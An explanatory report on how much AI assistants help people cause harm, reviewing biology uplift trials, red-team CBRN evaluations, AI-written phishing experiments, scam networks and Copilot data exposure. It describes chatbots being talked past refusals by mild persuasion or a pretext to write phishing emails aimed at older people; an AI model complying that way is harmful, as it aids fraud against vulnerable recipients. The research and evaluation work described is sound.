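Some people who intend to hurt others use chatbots in the same way testers do. On 1 January 2025, an active-duty US Army special forces soldier caused an explosion in Las Vegas that injured seven people, and killed himself. Las Vegas police announced the following week that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. The sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device of this kind.

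According to the police, the soldier had asked ChatGPT factual questions, including some about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot's answers contained only information already public on the internet and warned against harmful or illegal activities. If that is right, the soldier got answers without having to bypass a refusal, and ignored the warnings that came with them.

The police established that he used ChatGPT, but nothing they announced shows that he needed it. He might have found the same facts with a search engine in slightly more time. His military background also makes him a poor example of a beginner who could do something new because of an assistant. At most, the public evidence shows that ChatGPT made part of his research more convenient.

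Authorities cited by ABC News say gunmen have also used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. In the Canadian case, at Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had already banned the suspect's account. The assistant's contribution is hard to judge from the statement that an attacker "used AI to plan." The chatbot may have supplied a fact the attacker would not otherwise have known, or helped turn a vague fantasy into a timetable, or the attacker may have asked about things anyone can look up.

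Attackers will often turn out to have used a chatbot, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. A survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults use them. If attackers use chatbots at the same rate, roughly half would have a chatbot history that police could find, and some would have mentioned their plans in it, as earlier attackers did in search histories and notebooks. A growing number of such cases would partly reflect wider chatbot use. To show that an assistant contributed, investigators would need to find an answer that the attacker followed and probably could not have obtained otherwise, or a stalled plan that the attacker resumed because of the assistant's help.

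In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model, according to ABC News. It would be useful to know why they failed. If the model refused the important questions, the safeguards deserve some credit. If it answered them but the users lacked parts or workshop skills, a better-equipped group might get further with the same answers.

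The known cases are also unrepresentative. They come from police, who examine a person's devices after an attack or an arrest, and from companies, which report the misuse they detect. People who lost interest after a refusal would be missing, as would people whose misuse nobody noticed. Counting known cases therefore can't show whether assistants have increased the number of attacks, or how many attacks their refusals have prevented.

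## Whether novices can do more with an assistant's help

Police can establish that an attacker used a chatbot, but not how well the attacker would have done without it. Uplift trials compare how volunteers do with and without a chatbot on a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who lack the relevant skill and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and an internet connection, but only one also gets language models. Ideally, the graders don't know which group each person was in. People who choose to use an assistant may be more able or more determined to begin with. In a large enough trial, random assignment spreads those people about evenly between the groups, so a sizeable difference in results probably comes from the assistant.

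The comparison group can use the internet because a person planning harm can too, and facts that a search engine could also have found shouldn't count as help from the assistant. Some researchers keep this group from seeing AI summaries in search results, either by blocking them on the network or by telling volunteers to use a results page without them. This isolates what language models add, but compares them with a kind of search that is becoming less common.

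Choosing the task is harder. If most people can do it unaided, an assistant has little room to improve their results, and if almost nobody can do it even with help, the researchers learn little. The task also has to be safe, so researchers use exam-style questions, harmless laboratory procedures or written plans that experts grade, all of which leave out part of what a real attacker would have to do.

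### Written and computer tasks

Novices do much better with an assistant's help when the task is to answer questions or solve problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to programming and design problems that could take up to 13 hours. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which tests AI models, or SecureBio, which studies biological threats. Assisted participants could use several mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare the models' answers. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, and true effects from 2.63 to 6.87 times fit the data reasonably well (the 95% interval).

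The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so "times more accurate" describes it loosely. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a right answer rose close to fourfold, from one right for every 19 wrong to one right for about every five wrong. Even with help, the novices got more than four in five answers wrong, partly because many questions required them to pick every correct statement in a list to get credit.

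Novices using models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had experts' scores. In a test on solving problems in virology experiments, for example, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts scored 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' advantage may come from having more time.

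The models made no clear difference on one long design task, where people scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect this removed the part of the work where models help most, finding the right material. That would fit the earlier point that an assistant adds little when a single page already contains what a person needs. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is only weak evidence.

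The study was only partly randomised. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, to work with or without models on the computer tasks. The results for six of the eight task sets therefore depend on ten people. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part, but its size could easily differ in another group.

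Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On questions about molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Some novices must have seen a correct answer and rejected it. Most tried to check what the models told them, about half were unsure which model to believe, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, was an exception. Assisted novices scored 28% on it and the best model scored 21%, although a few participants had found some of the questions online. On the whole, people would probably gain more from the same models if they had more practice or copied the models' answers.

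Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of assisted participants had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the questions participants answered after each task was about safeguards. A language model searched their written responses for complaints about refusals or filters and found none from 89.6% of them. Someone who met a refusal, reworded the request and never mentioned it would count as having had no difficulty. The same analysis recorded "LLM refusal" for 22% of participants in the condition without models, so either it made mistakes or the label doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

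The safeguards evidently didn't stop people from scoring well. But several task sets covered ordinary laboratory knowledge, and blocking those questions would have blocked students too. Participants could also switch models within one research tool. When the researchers gave the long design task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it, but this would have been only a minor obstacle to someone who could easily switch to the other two.

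### Laboratory work

Doing laboratory work is much harder than answering questions about it. In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's five basic tasks, which together resemble the process of producing a virus. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions. They had safety training but no written procedures, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

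The researchers gave 77 participants internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only internet access. Without the filters, the first group may have got more help from the models than customers could get from them in a consumer app.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If one more person in the assisted group had finished, the two rates would have been almost identical.

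The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence about a moderate one.

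Most forecasters had expected the models to help. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for predictions before the results were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the median answers were 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists among them, who presumably knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for novices.

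The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the assisted group got that far. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They also did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than one planned in advance. Still, a modest benefit looks more likely than none.

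A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, points the same way but adds little evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so finishing didn't depend only on the tools being compared. The comparison group's total after a second attempt is unclear, because the paper gives it as three of five but reports one person finishing at first and only one more later.

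### Why novices did better on paper than in the laboratory

The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, because the Scale AI and Active Site studies used many of the same ones. Chance doesn't explain it well either. The largest effect that fits the main laboratory result, 2.62, is about the same as the smallest that fits the written one, 2.63. (One is a ratio of rates and the other a ratio of odds, but the two are nearly equal when success is rare.)

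A better explanation is that participants in the written study began with a question in which experts had already decided what mattered and put it into words. A novice could paste the text into a model, and four in five asked a model for a direct answer at some point. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something looks wrong, realise that it matters and describe it. Two in five of Active Site's assisted participants never gave a model a picture of their work. Laboratory evidence is also messier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that routine experiments produce ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss.

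Some skills are hard to put into words, such as handling samples without contaminating them or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and researchers call these tacit knowledge. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that text describes badly. Trained scientists also get less help from AI in the laboratory than in the rest of their work, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall cites in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

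*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzes the conversations and notebooks of participants in the Active Site study, and complicates the common view that the study proved tacit knowledge was the obstacle. It found that the models often gave wrong advice about a choice that participants made entirely on a computer before starting one of the tasks. The original coding had counted 56 assisted participants as getting past this point. By the new count, only 29 began the hands-on work with a choice that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task, although people who chose correctly may also have been better at the hands-on work. In an early version of the study at Los Alamos, a ChatGPT that could handle video and speech repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A volunteer at the machine can see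 that this is wrong, but many mistakes are much less obvious.

Wrong advice also does more harm in a laboratory than on a written test. Instead of losing one mark, a beginner can lose days of work and not know which step caused the failure. People who deferred to the models did better in the written study, but deferring would be risky for someone who can't check an answer before acting on it. By the end of the Active Site trial, participants with models thought them less helpful than they had in the second week, while participants without them had become more convinced that models would have helped.

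Laboratory tasks also have many steps, and a person has to get all of them right. Suppose a beginner has a 40% chance of managing each of three independent steps. Only 6.4% of beginners will finish (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). An assistant that raises the chance for one step to 50% raises the total to 8%, or about one extra person in a group of 77. This may be why Hong and colleagues saw benefits partway through the work but not in the number of people who finished. But if an assistant raises the chance for all three steps to 56%, nearly 18% finish. Completion rates could stay low for some time and then rise quickly once models stop failing at the step that holds most people back.

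### Newer models

The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled its participants, and handle badly worded requests better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat of the trial, though how much more is a guess. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of assisted novices to finish in a repeat with 2026 models. That seems low if bad advice was the main obstacle, but the forecasters made their estimate before the reanalysis came out.

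Some recent evidence comes from tests of models working without a novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models now match or exceed experts on one of the computer task sets that Zhang and colleagues used. In the same work, a laboratory robot successfully carried out a basic procedure using instructions written by a model. Such a robot would spare its user some of the manual work, but few novices have one.

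Deciding what to do next is still difficult for the models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models the records available at 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so a different but sensible choice would lose marks. The models interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they already had much of the knowledge needed to choose better. Novices, unlike experienced scientists, usually can't supply such hints.

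This suggests that people with some training may gain more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly argues that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. There are far fewer such people than users of consumer apps, but a larger share of them could act on what they learn. Trials with novices would not measure this kind of uplift.

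Trials also take too long to keep up with new models. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher on the Active Site trial says that companies released four leading models during it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether faster tests are still a good guide, and thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

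According to the same post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Participants might have got more out of the models with longer practice. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials or hide what they were doing, so a real attempt would be harder.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift only about doubled the estimated risk. The earlier model of wider access would suggest a larger increase, but the smaller one makes sense because the forecast also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, which don't depend on what novices can do.

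### Attack plans in four fields

A much larger study, published in July 2026 by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, went beyond biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 "red teams", or people playing attackers. The paper also gives the number of participants as 527, so most teams were probably single people. For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant science but could not have finished a degree in it. These novices therefore had some scientific training, unlike the English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study. The nuclear scenario had no minimum coursework requirement.

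Some participants planned with only a search engine, and some with a model that Amazon was testing before release. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts then scored the plans for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which ones were made with the model's help.

The researchers called an improvement "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, after correcting for the number of scores they were comparing, and equal to at least a tenth of the scale, such as 10 points out of 100. Both conditions had to hold for writing a plan from scratch and for revising an existing one.

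Of the four fields, the model met this threshold only in the radiological one, and it made the least difference in biology. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and when retested, the model no longer met the threshold in any field.

The model may still have helped in the other three fields. A model that greatly improved first drafts but did little for revisions would fail this test, as would one that raised every score by 8%. The threshold suits a company that wants to avoid false alarms, but a regulator worried about missing a real danger might set it lower. Amazon was judging its own product, although it published an unfavourable result. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' opinions about what would have happened.

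The study also shows why a high grade for a model's answers doesn't prove uplift. In the chemical field, experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of the assisted plans they assessed, yet the model provided no material uplift there. Participants with a search engine may have found equally good material, or those with the model may have been unable to use what it gave them.

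### From biology to violence and fraud

These results are a reason not to apply a figure from biology to other crimes. Gupta and colleagues used the same model and threshold in four fields and still got different answers. An uplift of 1.4 or 4.16 applies to the tasks tested, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a stabbing or a fake invoice. It is more useful to ask which part of a crime is difficult and whether a model can do that part.

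For simpler kinds of violence, lack of knowledge is rarely what stops people. If 80% of those who tried could succeed without help, an assistant could raise the rate by at most a quarter, to 100%. A success rate doesn't capture the effect of the kind of encouragement some of CCDH's testers received, and these trials couldn't measure that effect because their participants had no wish to hurt anyone.

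Email fraud is more like the written tasks, because it has no laboratory stage at which a clumsy beginner can ruin the model's work. A failed message also does a swindler little harm, since he can send a thousand and keep the wording that works. This suggests that an assistant helps novices more with fraud than with laboratory work, unless the templates that swindlers already copy from one another are just as good as what it writes. A fraudulent message succeeds only if it fools its recipient, so accuracy on an exam can't settle the question. Researchers can test whether messages fool people by sending harmless imitations and counting the clicks.

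## Fraudulent emails written with AI assistants

A swindler's email can have the same wording as a real charity's appeal. It is fraudulent because the charity doesn't exist or the money goes to someone else, and neither fact appears in the text. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) concludes that nobody can generally tell a sender's intention from the content of a message alone. A model often has even less information than the recipient, because it writes the draft before the user has added a link or chosen a sending address.

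Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that safety is not a property of a model, as the Berkman Klein Center (2024) summarised. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their argument fits the charity letter well, but it fits less well when a user admits to planning a fraud, or asks for a message in the name of a tax office or a bank, which few honest people need. A refusal can catch those requests. But security trainers and novelists do sometimes need such messages, and a swindler can claim to be either.

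### The Reuters test

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into revealing sensitive information, often through a link to a fake website. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, describes a test of whether popular chatbots would help someone target older Americans, who reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. Reporters tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Grok wrote a phishing email on request and added a warning not to use it. The other five mostly refused when the reporters made their intent clear, but complied after mild persuasion or a simple pretext.

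The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok declined a request, then granted it a few minutes later in a new conversation. ChatGPT refused to write emails that would deceive older people into donating to a fake charity, then wrote "fundraising" emails for a fictional non-profit when the tester persisted. These were ordinary appeals with a space for a link.

Heiding and Lermen measured refusals more systematically, with 240 requests of four kinds to six models. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests of at least one kind. One kind never mentioned fraud, so a model that complied with it may have taken the request at face value.

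Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, tested whether the emails worked. Five of the chatbots had written several dozen emails, and the reporters chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive people. They left out the sixth chatbot, Gemini, because they had too few volunteers to test all six. The 108 volunteers were older people from two Californian groups who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Each received up to three messages, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked on a link.

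The 11% is the share of volunteers who clicked, and most volunteers received more than one email. Heiding and Lermen report 12 clicks from 268 emails, a rate of about 4.5% per email. Reuters cites a comparable per-email rate from the email-security firm Proofpoint, whose clients fooled their employees with 5.8% of the test emails they sent in 2024. The chatbots' emails therefore did about as well as ordinary training emails, although office workers and older volunteers may respond differently.

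The test had no comparison with human-written messages, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more convincing. Picking the most persuasive emails probably raised the click rate, while telling volunteers that the study was about email may have lowered it. The 11% figure comes from only 108 people, so a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 18% would fit the data.

Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks, while ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's drew none. These counts are not a ranking of the chatbots, because the reporters picked different messages from each one and sent them in different numbers. Even if every email had the same 4.5% chance of a click, DeepSeek's 40 emails would draw none about one time in six.

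Clicking a link in a fraudulent email also does not necessarily lead to a loss. One volunteer who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given his card details to a real swindler the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which recommends that organisations measure leaked passwords and how often staff report suspicious messages, as well as clicks.

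### Comparisons with human-written messages

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) included comparison groups, which the Reuters test lacked. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. The study divided 101 people into four groups. Emails written entirely by AI drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by human experts. The share was 56% for emails that AI produced with a person's help and 12% for the control group. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, so the true click rate for AI emails could be 25 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for the experts' emails. The gap between the AI emails and the control group is too large for chance to explain.

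A much larger experiment had different results. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. When a whole group received the same email, 4.1% clicked on the one written by a human and 3.7% on the one written by AI, a difference easily explained by chance. When the emails were personalized, 24.2% clicked on those written by a human and 10.0% on those written by AI.

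The generic human email came from a template the university had already used, much as a scammer might reuse an old scam. It was about a password and the AI's was about a survey, so the two emails differed in topic as well as author. Still, the result suggests that an assistant does little to make a message sent unchanged to thousands of people more persuasive, because copied templates already work about as well.

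Personalisation seems to help more, though probably less than the researchers' headline finding of a near tripling in the click rate suggests. The personalised emails went only to people a web search had found something about, while most of the generic ones went to people it had found nothing about. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public information, and the click rates in those groups averaged just under 6%. AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 compared with that average.

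The human advantage in personal emails is unlikely to be due to chance, even though only 99 of those emails arrived. But a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human emails, while the AI emails came from small models that can run on a single graphics card. Czybik and colleagues chose small models partly because an attacker who wanted secrecy might do the same. In an informal trial, ChatGPT compiled better profiles of recipients than these models did, so a commercial model might well have narrowed the gap.

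Even the small models got more clicks per hour than the expert, who spent seven minutes on each email and got about two clicks per hour of work. The models took about 45 seconds per email, at a cost of about 3 cents, and got roughly eight clicks per hour on one machine. A swindler who wants as many victims as possible would therefore prefer the models' emails, even though they are less convincing.

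Both studies compared AI with experts, and neither measured how well novices write fraudulent emails on their own. A novice who can now send emails as good as an expert's has gained a lot, but the studies don't show how much. They also show little about how much an assistant helps a swindler who doesn't speak the victim's language, which may be where it helps most.

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small pilot with text messages. GPT-4's messages fooled people 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%, according to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026). Participants correctly identified whether a human or AI had written a message 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, so advice to look for signs of AI writing is unlikely to protect anyone.

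Many frauds also continue long after the first message. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams that lead to fake investments, 46% of participants did what an AI chat partner asked, compared with 18% for human operators. The conversations lasted about a week, and popular safety filters flagged none of the scam dialogues, according to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026). Filters face the same difficulty here as with the charity letter, because most of the scammer's messages are ones a real friend would send.

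### What OpenAI has reported about scam networks

Model providers can read the conversations behind the accounts they close, so they have some evidence of what criminals do with assistants, which experiments can't show. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One group wrote an entire group chat in Chinese between imaginary investors and translated it in a single block. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory beds and to manage its accounts.

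OpenAI concludes that every scam operation it banned in 2025 used AI mainly to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. Consistent with this, three people whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions. The security firm Sophos (2026), which investigates attacks on its customers, also found that AI adds scale and better language to old techniques. Proofpoint's *2026* (2026) describes AI-assisted email campaigns as "much sloppier" than the warnings suggested.

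Speeding up an old method of fraud can still do a great deal of harm. The simple model of misuse described earlier counted each criminal once, but a swindler who can write to ten times as many people may find ten times as many victims, even if the emails are no more persuasive. Translation also lets a gang target people in countries it couldn't previously reach.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated scheme. A network in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men, and an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist answered those who responded. Human workers using ChatGPT then pressed them for increasingly large payments. OpenAI estimates that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. In such a case, the app company that is supposed to supervise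 the model's users may be committing the fraud itself.

In a second case, swindlers posed as lawyers who could recover money people lost to earlier scams. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to create false credentials. OpenAI cautions that its evidence about the losses in both cases comes mainly from what the swindlers typed, which it couldn't verify. It also believes that the way a scam reaches people, such as through targeted advertising, affects its success whether or not the swindlers use AI.

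A provider sees only its own users, and OpenAI notes that offenders may use different companies' models at different stages. OpenAI would also have seen little of an operation like the one Czybik and colleagues simulated. They used its GPT-4o to write the generic AI email and some invented examples for training the small models, but the small models then wrote the personalised emails on the researchers' own machines. Even investigators who examine a victim's computer can't confirm in many incidents whether the attacker used AI, according to Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026), the Japanese edition of its report.

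Providers also choose which cases to publish, so a report without scams doesn't mean that scams had stopped. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two political campaigns and no scams.

OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. The true ratio may be lower, because OpenAI can count requests to check for a scam far more easily than requests to help with one. People who are worried about a message usually ask openly whether it is a scam, while a scammer may ask for a polite business letter. Even so, an assistant that refused all discussion of suspicious emails would turn away the many people who want help avoiding fraud.

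### What a mail program adds

A user of a standalone chatbot has to find recipients and send the message separately, while a mail program already holds contacts and past correspondence and can send the message itself. These features help a swindler most in a stolen account, where an assistant could search years of mail and help the thief write to people who trust the owner. A newly opened account has no useful correspondence, so only the ability to send matters.

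Past correspondence could make a fraud more believable by supplying true details, though more information doesn't always help. In the university experiment, about 6% of the people with the longest profiles clicked on an AI-personalised email, compared with more than 12% of the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compared messages with four levels of workplace detail, but it relied on survey answers, which may differ from what people would do with a real email.

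Accurate details make it harder to judge a message by its wording, so the recipient needs evidence of where it came from. With sender authentication, the receiving mail system checks whether the domain in the sender's address, the part after the @ sign, authorised the message. This can expose an outsider who forges a familiar address. But a scammer can register a similar-looking domain and authenticate mail from it, and mail from a stolen account passes the check because it comes from that account. Heiding and Lermen also propose digital identities that let recipients verify senders, and identity checks on people who register domains. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in, which helps keep thieves out of accounts.

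A thief can use an account's contacts to find out whom its owner knows. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI-written internal phishing emails on roughly 9,000 university employees. The emails were at least as effective as human-written ones, and exploited trust and differences in rank between colleagues. When an outsider uses a colleague's name, the mail program can help by warning the recipient that the name is familiar but the address is new. But if it warned about every new address, people would soon stop reading the warnings.

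A recipient's own AI assistant may hide signs that an email is fraudulent. Sadek and Kuznetsov (2025) report in *Your AI Just Got Catphished* that an AI tool connected to email mistook the display name, which senders can choose, for the sender's true identity. If a tenant's assistant summarised an email as "your landlord has new bank details" and left out the unfamiliar address, the tenant would miss the best sign of fraud. The mail program should therefore check the sender's address with conventional software and show any warning next to the summary. Recipients can also confirm a change of bank details by calling a number they already have, which works equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* similarly holds that people's defences against phishing remain largely the same.

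The mail company has the most control when emails are sent. Gmail requires the user to approve a suggested reply before it goes out, which protects users from the assistant's mistakes but does not protect recipients from a dishonest user. Limiting how many emails an account can send does reduce the harm to recipients. If 4% of recipients click, an account that can send 2,000 emails a day produces 80 clicks, and one that can send 100 produces four. The swindler then needs 20 accounts to do the same damage, which costs more and creates more chances of detection. A limit of 100 would also block a club secretary writing to 300 members, so companies may want to give new accounts a low limit and raise it as they establish a normal pattern of use. Sending limits do not stop a thief who sends one false invoice to one customer.

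Some checks look for many near-copies of the same email. Heiding and Lermen point out that AI weakens these checks because a model can word every copy differently at almost no cost. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on their attacks, which they had exempted from the filter during the experiment. Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names would have been a reliable signal once someone had spotted the campaign. A check that compares links, domains, sender names and the timing of messages may therefore still recognise a batch in which every email is worded differently. Reports from recipients also help because one person who recognises the fraud can alert the mail company to the rest of the batch.

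Unlike the provider of a standalone chatbot, a mail company with a built-in assistant can see both the request for a draft and what the user does with it. A request for one fundraising letter is unremarkable, but a week-old account looks suspicious if it requests 200 versions and sends them to strangers, many of whom report them. Connecting the two records would mean more monitoring of ordinary users' mail, but limits and checks at the sending stage don't require it. They also apply to messages written by hand or with a model running on a home computer, which the assistant's refusals can't prevent.

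None of these studies tested a writing tool inside a mail program or gave a model a real mailbox to work from. The threat reports don't provide this evidence either, since OpenAI's scam cases involve ChatGPT accounts and an API customer. Mail companies could begin by comparing how often accounts closed for fraud and honest accounts of the same age had used the built-in writing tool. To learn whether the tool made the fraud more effective, researchers would need volunteers willing to share their correspondence, so that they could compare messages written with and without access to that correspondence.

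## How mail and file assistants disclose data to the wrong people

An assistant with access to a mailbox can also give private data to someone who has no right to see it, even when nobody is using it to deceive anyone. The person who asked may have done nothing wrong. The best-documented cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Researchers have found similar problems in Google's office assistant, so the number of Copilot cases probably reflects how many people test it as well as how safe it is.

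### What the assistant can reach and where its answers go

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the app's software searches only what that employee has permission to access. Microsoft says the search can cover emails, files, chats and meetings, as well as the web. It also says that permission to view is enough, so Copilot can quote from a file the employee can read but not edit. The same rule applies to contractors and other outsiders whom an organisation has let into a shared workspace.

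Copilot gets no extra access, but it makes existing access much easier to use. An employee once had to know that a file existed or come across it while browsing. Now a question about a subject can bring up a file the employee has never heard of.

The permission check controls what goes into Copilot's answer but not who reads it afterwards. The answer appears in the app, and Microsoft keeps a copy in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where the organisation's compliance staff can search for it. The employee can paste the answer into an email or ask Copilot to turn it into a document for other people. If the answer contains a link, opening it may pass information to whoever runs the linked site. An assistant with a sending tool can put the answer straight into a message.

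### Files shared with too many people

Suppose a company has 400 employees, five of whom work in human resources. One of the five saves the payroll spreadsheet on an internal site so that the other four can use it, and accepts a sharing option that gives all staff access. For months this does no harm, because nobody else knows where the file is. Then a warehouse supervisor preparing for a pay review asks Copilot, "What do supervisors here earn?" Copilot finds the spreadsheet, checks that the supervisor has permission to open it, and lists four colleagues' salaries.

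Refusals can't protect this spreadsheet, because HR staff ask for its contents in the same words as employees who shouldn't see them. Suppose HR staff ask Copilot 60 questions about pay each month, and the other 395 employees ask 100. Most of those 100 are about the employee's own payslip or the company's published pay bands, but five return figures from the spreadsheet. If the model refused every question about pay, it would turn away 155 legitimate requests to stop five. It might also miss a request to summarise the warehouse budget, which would draw on the same figures without mentioning pay.

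Better judgement of intent wouldn't help either, because the supervisor meant no harm. The model would need an accurate record of who should see the spreadsheet to answer correctly, and the only record is the permission setting, which is wrong.

Microsoft offers several ways to limit what Copilot can find. An administrator can hide a site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing anyone's permissions, or restrict the site to a named group. According to Microsoft, the restriction shuts out everyone outside the group, including people who already have a link.

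| Change | HR asks Copilot | Supervisor asks Copilot | Supervisor opens the file directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gets the figures | Gets the figures | Can open it |
| Model refuses questions about pay | Refused | Refused, unless the question avoids the subject | Can open it |
| Site hidden from Copilot | Nothing from the file | Nothing from the file | Can open it |
| Site restricted to the five HR staff | Gets the figures | Nothing from the file | Cannot open it |

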